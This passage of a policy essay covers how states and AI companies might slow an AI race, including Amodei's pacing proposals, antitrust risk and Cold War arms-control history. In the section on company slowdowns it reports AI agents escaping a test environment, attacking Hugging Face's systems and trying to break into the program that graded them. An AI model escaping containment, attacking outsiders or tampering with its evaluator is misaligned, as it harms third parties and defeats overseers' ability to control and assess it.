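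Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think only a lack of trust keeps the two states from holding back. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is again the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. An agreement could then survive even if inspectors missed many violations.

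In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, an American government believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers human extinction and Chinese domination equally bad. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent chance of disaster instead of 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build.

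The examples differ mainly in the value of winning alone, which is a fifth of the value of mutual restraint in the illustration and nine-tenths in the American example. A government that thinks war, loss of control and dictatorship are all likely needs much less trust in its rival before it holds back than one that believes its engineers have the problem under control.

It is also unclear whether inspections could provide that trust. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike and intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from ordinary commercial work. That looks doubtful while companies develop their most advanced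 models as commercial products.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state that is unwilling to slow down might still lower the risk of attack by convincing rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest also call this "restraint", though it concerns how a state uses its lead rather than how fast it builds. A promise alone is weak evidence, because an aggressive state would make it as readily as a peaceful one. To be believed, the leader needs to do something that would demand too great a sacrifice from a state that was bluffing.

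Spending money in advance does not work as a signal of peaceful intent, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked while it builds its lead. Let *V* be what the aggressive state expects to gain by crushing its rivals and *m* the cost of the signal. If it pays *m* in advance, it ends up with *V* − *m* if it attacks and −*m* if it does not, so attacking is still better by *V*. If it pays *m* only for breaking its promise not to attack, attacking is worth *V* − *m* and keeping the promise is worth 0, so it has no reason to attack as long as *m* is at least *V*.

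The penalty for breaking an agreement must be as large as the gain from breaking it, which here is dominance over every rival. A financial penalty that looks crushing today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Leaders also change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do.

Domestic institutions could impose part of the penalty. A president who had publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty might lose support for breaking the promise, though Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for deceiving an adversary to benefit the United States. Congress may be a better check, but current law lets presidents use limited force without prior approval if they report it within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. A strike using advanced AI could be over well within that limit, and the executive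 has argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities.

Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force, and narrowing the exceptions that let them hide covert operations from most members of its intelligence committees. Congress could also bar the Pentagon from telling only a few legislators about AI-derived weapons. These rules would give more people a chance to object before an attack, and make it more politically damaging for a president to override them. A more speculative idea is to house American AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. The United States would keep using the chips remotely unless that happened.

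These measures would probably not satisfy a rival certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it. Real governments are likely to be unsure of both, so modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking. Dodge and Hochberg treat American law as a handicap because it would bind the United States to agreements that China could ignore. Patell and Guest's reasoning implies that it is partly an asset, since rivals have less to fear from a government that cannot easily break its promises. Patell and Guest do not say how a country with different institutions could make the same kind of promise.

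## The view that companies can slow down together

The leading American AI companies all answer to the same Congress and courts, so a joint slowdown should be easier to arrange among them than between the US and Chinese governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was an incident in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months,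 a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to study those behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

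### What the company leaders propose

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They might come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banking supervisors already work this way in some large banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

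Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In Holland & Knight's example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before developing it further. The companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China's.

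Sam Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would only delay their release. None of these replies committed a company to a particular pace.

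On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could also stop models that passed a given level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests none himself.

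Amodei's most novel proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March. Under a 90-day rule, it could use the model for safety research at once and sell it if the model passed the required tests, but could not use it to develop the next frontier model until 30 May. Its engineers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the next one would probably arrive less than 90 days late. The rule would cause the most delay when a new model was far better at research than the last, which is the case Amodei worries about. Anthropic began testing a 14-day version on itself.

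He still opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so large.

### What a company gains or loses by slowing down

Companies compete for a small pool of skilled people, some of whom care about safety. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes this mechanism but suspects that some applicants praise a practice to help them get the job. Rivals might then overestimate how much the practice matters.

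Other evidence suggests that staff want restraint. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees across every American frontier company signed an open letter on automated AI development. The letter asked the government to support work on the tools needed to pace it, a milder request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But employees give up little by signing, and a resignation or a refused job offer would put more pressure on an employer.

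Customers may also reward caution. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse Amodei's call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This incentive works best when the harm falls on the buyer. A company would not lose customers in the same way if its model served the buyer well while attacking somebody else's computers, or if the model escaped before the company sold it.

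Legal liability can make companies pay for harm to outsiders. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. A company that rushed out a model could then face damages that cancelled the profit from releasing it early. But courts act after the harm is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough.

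A serious accident at one company could also harm the others, if customers stopped trusting AI or a frightened legislature imposed rules on everyone. This shared risk gives companies an interest in each other's safety, and it is the strongest commercial argument for acting together. Amodei urges every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

The incentives against slowing are more immediate. Investors put 20 billion dollars into Musk's xAI in a single funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and they expect a return. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls even a six-week delay very substantial.

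### Why each company wants its rivals bound too

An example shows why a shared interest in avoiding accidents may not be enough to make companies slow down. Suppose four companies of equal size are racing. A company that slows down loses 2 in sales and position, but makes an accident less likely, which is worth 4 to the industry. Each company gets a quarter of that, or 1.

A company that slows alone gives up 2 and gains 1, so it is 1 worse off. If all four slow, each gives up 2 and gains 4, so each is 2 better off. But a company that keeps racing while the other three slow gains 3 and gives up nothing. Each would therefore like the others to slow down while it keeps racing.

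Even a company that sincerely wants a slower race needs a rule that applies to everyone, unless the staff, customers and lower legal exposure it gains by slowing are together worth more than 1. The numbers are invented, but company leaders describe the same problem. In July 2026, leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

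In the two-player game described earlier, an actor with a moderate reward for holding back also needs some confidence that its rival will do the same. Embedded evaluators who can see the rival's training runs could provide that confidence, but cheating would still bring an advantage unless somebody penalised it. In his second essay, Amodei addresses this by calling for mandatory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. He thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

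Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed rules are strict enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and tests won't restrain companies unless a bad result has consequences. Companies have also been reluctant to give evaluators as much access as employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If the rules are weak, every company could comply with them and keep racing.

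### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Because legislation takes time, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together before Congress acted. Antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts have long read it as covering only unreasonable restraints, and they use two tests to identify them.

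Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as a limit on output, since the term covers the quality and pace of production as well as its quantity. If a court found that the pact's only purpose was to slow down, even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal.

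The Supreme Court faced a similar argument in 1978. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and does not allow competitors to decide otherwise. AI companies would have to show that their agreement does more than suppress competition.

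The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter a lot. Companies that fund safety research together, but each decide alone when to release their models, have a much better defence than companies that promise each other to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their own options by their choice of words, and that they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.

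David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law should protect agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because preventing one increases output in the long run. Roger Alford, once the division's second in command, warns that competitors who agree not to introduce safety measures could face charges of holding down quality. European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up exhaust gases beyond what the law required. An AI safety standard could create the same legal risk if companies treated it as a maximum.

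Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. With a waiver, companies would know in advance which discussions the authorities would not treat as collusion. Its legal form would determine how much it protected them. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers could still sue. Congress could grant a full exemption. An existing statute on joint research and production offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

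Many antitrust experts think an exemption is unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked specialists of various political views about the question. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another wanted binding regulation because the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe.

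OpenAI's Altman also said that the companies need not wait for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that they were working on an industry standards body. Such a body may be lawful if it sets technical standards and each company controls its own timetable. A rule limiting how fast they all improve their models would be much harder to defend.

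Legislation would largely avoid the problem. A company that waits 90 days because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its rivals. A company can also choose to admit evaluators or delay a model, as long as it really makes that decision independently.

### The consumer lawsuit

The legal risk became concrete on 18 September, when four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind the chatbot Grok. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in northern California, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of their paid subscriptions. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they seek an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

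The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and cite no leaked documents. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false, but they object to private companies settling the matter among themselves.

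The companies may not have made an agreement at all. Section 1 does not forbid companies to reach the same decision independently, and Musk's prediction that research would not slow does little to show that he promised to slow it. Lehane's confirmation that talks went on for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, but it does not show that the companies discussed limiting progress. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that subscribers lost something, which may be difficult while companies keep releasing new models.

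SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoke arbitration, but a judge refused to separate it from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November. The ruling did not settle whether the companies broke the law. Even if they win, the threat of triple damages gives their lawyers a reason to discourage any discussion of pace. Fear of antitrust liability therefore pushes companies away from coordination that would make caution easier, even though fear of liability for an accident pushes them towards caution.

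### Would the rules protect the leaders from competition?

Some critics suspect that the companies' real aim is market power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also says that Amodei gives little thought to who would control the regulators.

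Amodei answers that the rules would cover only frontier companies. This protects ordinary start-ups, but it does less for a challenger trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay the full cost of audits and evaluators just as it became a serious rival. Companies valued at around a trillion dollars can easily afford that. They would also have more influence than the challenger over a private standards body they had founded.

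Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants companies to stay liable even when they comply with regulation. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits. The waiting period would also apply first to whichever company had just moved ahead. The critics' case is strongest against a private agreement or a broad exemption, and weaker against a law that an independent agency enforces.

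### The charge that the aim is to contain China

Chinese state media object that the plan would hold China back. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times* accusing Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. *China Daily* compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

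Amodei says openly that he wants China to stay behind in AI. He supports restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first would be dangerous in itself. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

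The Chinese newspapers are therefore right that he wants to contain China, but that aim cannot explain the whole plan. The waiting period would slow American companies, and a strategist who cared only about beating China would not propose it. The two aims are in tension. Keeping chips from China protects the American lead and so makes it easier for American companies to slow down, but it also gives Beijing reason to see their restraint as a way to lock in that lead, and to refuse to slow down in return.

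## The view that voters and organised groups can make restraint pay

Amodei wants Congress to make a slowdown binding, and members of Congress answer to voters and to the groups that organise and fund campaigns. Some scholars think pressure from voters and such groups can lead even the leaders of great powers to hold back in an arms race. Their best evidence comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders bargained over nuclear weapons while dealing with generals, scientists, legislators and, in the United States, protesters. Unlike Solingen's fence-sitters, both states had huge arsenals pointed at each other, so if fear of a rival always overrode domestic politics, it should have done so in this case.

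### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game that a leader plays at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, officials, party figures and interest groups sit at the other. A leader may lose office at the second table for making a concession that made sense at the first.

Any deal therefore has to win approval at home. Putnam calls this approval ratification, even where nobody votes. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Putnam calls the deals that would win approval in a country its "win-set", and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

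Suppose Soviet leaders will sign only if the United States cuts its missiles by at least 20 per cent, and the US Senate will approve a cut of at most 30 per cent. Any cut in that range can pass. If a crisis lowers the Senate's limit to 15 per cent, no deal is possible, however much both leaders want one. If the limit falls only to 22 per cent, the president may get a better bargain, because American negotiators can truthfully say that the Senate will accept no more. President Jimmy Carter's officials used this argument with Panama, warning that a canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

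A leader may also make a promise in good faith and then fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". A rival must therefore judge whether the leader can win that approval, as well as whether the leader is honest.

Demands from abroad can help people at home who already want the same thing. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, and Carter agreed to lift controls on American oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy but could not have won without the foreign demand.

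### What protest changed

Anti-nuclear protesters had the most influence when leaders were still deciding whether to negotiate and about what. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people in many countries. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas. According to *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that an end to testing had to come first.

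Ronald Reagan was harder to move. His administration planned to delay new talks until it had completed a massive modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop the arms race where it stood, and on 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support it. Reagan never adopted the freeze, but Knopf finds that this pressure led his administration to begin talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and to work faster on its own proposals. The campaign also strengthened moderate officials, such as Secretary of State George Shultz, against hard-liners in the Pentagon.

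Once serious talks began, protesters had little say over the terms. They could help again at the end by working with a sympathetic president to get a treaty through the Senate.

Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student and began his research to find out whether it had made any difference. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), a statistical analysis of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek such talks.

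### How scientists reached the two governments

Soviet citizens could not vote their leaders out or organise a nuclear freeze movement, but scientists still conveyed ideas about arms control to the Kremlin, partly through contacts with Western colleagues. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that such networks of scientists had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s.

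In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three physicists who took part, recall that the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became his close adviser. Gorbachev took power the following March and stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August. In May 1986, Cochran proposed that an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations near both countries' test sites, which would help show that outsiders could verify a halt. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

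Organised groups could gain access to the American political system more easily, but it was slower to change policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American nuclear tests for as long as the Soviets did the same. Supporters needed another six years to win enough votes in the Senate.

*Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) attributes such differences to each country's political institutions, relations between state and society, and political culture. These determine whether a network can get a hearing, and then whether it can build a "winning coalition". In the Soviet Union few people had access to the top leaders, but those who did could change policy quickly. In the United States almost anyone could find a sympathetic member of Congress, but one member could do little without the support of many others.

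By the mid-1980s, churches and trade unions had helped win West Germany's main parties over to "common security", the idea that neither side is safe unless both feel safe. This remained a minority view in the United States, whose government responded to Gorbachev more cautiously.

The networks had relied on persuading one powerful leader. Evangelista found that after Soviet politics opened up in 1989, they could campaign more freely but got less of what they wanted. Persuading the leader was probably no longer enough once he had to contend with a real parliament and open rivals.

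### Why hawks can make deals more cheaply

Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, and his visit to China in 1972 gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go there. Hawks, who favour confrontation, seem better able to win support for a compromise than doves, who wanted one all along. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can also win approval for arms control but have to give more in return.

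In their model, a president gets (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the president values strength abroad compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher *g*. Suppose both countries spend 10 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 5 per cent. With invented values of *g*, the payoffs are:

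| President | No treaty | Both cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Hawk (*g* = 0.6) | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

A hawkish president and a dovish one both gain from a treaty if the rival keeps its word. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than with no treaty, but the dove is still slightly better off because of the money saved. A hawk will therefore sign only if the intelligence suggests that the rival will comply, while a dove might sign regardless. Most senators have not seen that intelligence, so only a hawk's signature reassures them.

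A dovish president can overcome this by winning the support of a hawkish senator who knows the subject well. That senator will want something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Colleagues can trust the endorsement even if they know about the trade, because the senator would have demanded much more to support an unsafe treaty. In the game described earlier, this concession reduces the president's domestic reward for restraint, *b*.

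Kreps and her co-authors checked the argument against two pairs of similar treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missiles and missile defences, in 1972, and the Senate approved them by 88 votes to 2. When Carter signed SALT II in 1979, he needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat who wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms. Carter had asked for 3 per cent. He raised his request to about 4 per cent in December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he withdrew the treaty. One historian of the episode believes the Senate would have approved it in August.

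The other pair came after the Cold War. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and relied on existing inspection rules. The Senate approved it unanimously. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 set a limit of 1,550 and created a new inspection system, but the Senate approved it by only 71 votes to 26, after Obama promised 85 billion dollars over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

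The wider record is similar. Republican presidents signed nine of the fifteen major arms control treaties with Moscow since 1945, and the Senate approved all nine, with no more than six votes against any of them. It approved four of the six that Democrats signed. The sample is too small to prove much, and Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference in approval rates. Relations with Moscow were also worse in 1979 and 2010 than when the Senate voted on the Republican treaty in each pair, so the presidents' reputations may explain only part of the contrast.

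The hawk's advantage may also depend on elections. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that Gorbachev, a dove, did at least as much as Reagan to end the Cold War. A dictator does not need to convince voters that a deal is wise. Senior officials may be able to remove him, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge the deal for themselves. Doves in such systems can therefore act on their preferences, and foreign leaders like dealing with them because they are keen to agree. Goldfien finds the same pairing of an elected hawk and an autocratic dove in the peace between Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Because he studied two successes, he cannot say how often such pairings fail.

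### The people who live from weapons

Military spending creates its own supporters. Manufacturers profit from it, the armed services get equipment they want, and towns near factories and bases get jobs, which gives their representatives in Congress reason to defend a weapon whether or not the country needs it. A treaty may slightly lower everyone's risk of war, but few people change their vote over that, while a worker whose factory is about to close may well do so. Eisenhower, a former general, warned about this "military-industrial complex" when he left office in 1961.

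Presidents have usually made concessions to win this coalition's support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the armed services, can defeat a treaty by telling senators it is dangerous. Before they backed SALT I, Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, although his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had planned to anyway. Nixon also did not seek a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not support one. Both countries could therefore add warheads even though the treaty limited their missiles.

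Carter crossed the same coalition when he cancelled the B-1 bomber. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly" because opponents took it as proof that Carter was soft on defence. Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

There is less evidence that manufacturers campaigned against the treaties themselves. Kreps and colleagues find that few interest groups engage directly with arms control, and those that do are mostly ideological. Manufacturers may have had little to fear from agreements that limited one weapon while the government paid for another. They would probably resist a limit more if it left them nothing else to sell.

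In the early 1980s, one of the heads of the Soviet missile industry proposed putting interceptors in orbit, but Velikhov's colleagues argued instead for much cheaper countermeasures to American defences. Snyder (1988) thought Gorbachev could change military policy mainly because the armed forces had lost their powerful place in the ruling coalition. Gorbachev's economic reforms required lower defence spending and more involvement in the world economy, which gave him the kind of domestic reason for restraint that Solingen would expect.

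### Did protest cause the agreements?

Leaders may have chosen restraint for their own reasons while protesters and scientists happened to be campaigning. When Evangelista published *Unarmed Forces*, a longer study of these networks, many observers considered the networks' influence negligible and gave the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy, but only a few bare accounts of economic pressure. Knopf's statistics cannot fully settle the matter, because people protest more when war seems likely, and the same danger may push leaders to negotiate.

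The timing of Reagan's shift is good evidence against the sceptics. His administration had planned to negotiate only after its arms build-up, but it began talks before the build-up was finished. This change came before Gorbachev took power in 1985, so his reforms cannot explain it. Economic trouble explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but not why he let American scientists place instruments near a nuclear test site. Risse-Kappen argues that the networks help explain the specific content of the new Soviet policy, which accounts based on power or economics leave unexplained.

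Protesters did not produce an agreement by themselves, however. Five years passed between the Central Park rally and the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by then Moscow had a leader eager for a deal. Voters who fear a weapon may also accept a new weapons programme as the remedy. Nine months after the rally, Reagan offered the public a space-based missile shield as an answer to the nuclear threat.

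### When domestic pressure worked

Campaigners did best when the rival was ready to reciprocate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and Eisenhower followed five months later. This helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. A threatening rival hurt the campaigners' cause. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, no promise of higher military spending could have saved the SALT II treaty.

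Each side's ability to check on the other also mattered. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because American opponents claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion in a deep cavern, and partly because Soviet leaders feared inspections on their territory. The seismic stations of 1986 helped ease both worries, and the Soviets' openness greatly impressed the House of Representatives.

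Campaigners also needed allies whom cautious legislators trusted, such as Senator Sam Nunn. He opposed the House's moratorium on nuclear tests, which failed. But when Reagan's plans for a missile shield threatened the 1972 treaty limiting such defences, Nunn joined the effort to protect the treaty, and it survived.

Finally, the outcome could depend on how many votes a measure needs. In 1992 supporters of a test moratorium passed it as an ordinary law, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with only 7 per cent of Republicans in favour. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has nevertheless complied with the treaty since 1998.

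## Was nuclear restraint produced at home or by outside pressure?

No stronger power could punish the United States or the Soviet Union for building missiles, but most other governments that thought about building nuclear weapons had to consider how a superpower would react. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, curbed their nuclear work after the United States demanded it. Solingen attributes such decisions largely to the leaders' supporters at home, but a simpler explanation is that both countries gave in to pressure from a stronger state.

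In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) sorts the explanations into three models. In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to counter foreign threats, especially nuclear ones. In the domestic politics model, the weapons serve the interests of particular politicians and officials. In the norms model, building or renouncing them symbolizes a country's modernity and identity. Solingen's account is a version of the domestic politics model. Sagan thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly.

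The security model describes the spread of nuclear weapons as a chain reaction. The American bomb led to the Soviet one, China's test in 1964 led to India's in 1974, and India's pushed Pakistan to follow. The model can also explain why a state gives up its weapons when the threat recedes. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that Cuban troops in Angola had made a deterrent seem necessary, and that the danger had since passed. Solingen warns against taking such statements at face value, because leaders would rather cite national security than admit they were thinking of their own political survival.

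Outside pressure adds to the security model. A powerful ally can protect a state so well that it needs no bomb, or threaten to withdraw that protection or cut off trade if the state tries to build one.

### Why some governments gave in and others did not

Taiwan and South Korea both worked on a nuclear option in the 1970s and backed down under American pressure. Taiwan faced the threat of a Chinese invasion and doubted American protection, while South Korea faced a hostile North. Washington's campaign against the South Korean programme ran from 1974 to 1976 and got Seoul to ratify the NPT, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018).

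Solingen accepts that the pressure mattered, but argues that Taiwan yielded so readily, when similar demands failed elsewhere, because its ruling party, the Kuomintang, relied on growth and stability to stay in power. The party needed foreign investment and export markets, and it used the reserves from exports to offset Taiwan's diplomatic isolation. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had similarly tied his rule to exports. She argues that even the alliance with the United States was partly a domestic choice, since it let both governments concentrate on growth.

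North Korea also had powerful protectors in China and the Soviet Union, both of which had supported it in war. It began its nuclear work long before the Soviet collapse gave it strong reason to fear abandonment. The Kim family ruled through *juche*, a doctrine of self-reliance, so few exporters stood to lose from a weapons programme. The comparison with the South supports Solingen's argument, although the two Koreas also had different patrons.

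Pakistan pursued nuclear weapons despite American commitments to its security. In 1974, the year of India's test, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it were satisfied with its conventional weapons (quoted in Debs and Monteiro 2016, *Nuclear Politics*). Bhutto may have said this to get American arms, but if he was sincere, economic cost would have mattered to him only if the country had felt safe.

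Israel is harder for Solingen to explain. Sagan suggests its programme may be the best example of a state seeking nuclear weapons to offset a conventional military threat. The programme also began before the NPT, in 1955 by one count. Solingen concentrates on the period after the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so that the governments she compares faced the same international rules.

The United States did not pressure every country equally, which may also explain which ones resisted. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) note in *The End of Inhibition?* that it struck deals with Israel, Pakistan and South Africa that kept their arsenals hidden but did not eliminate them. Lanoszka thinks the United States made an example of South Korea partly because its programme was an easy target.

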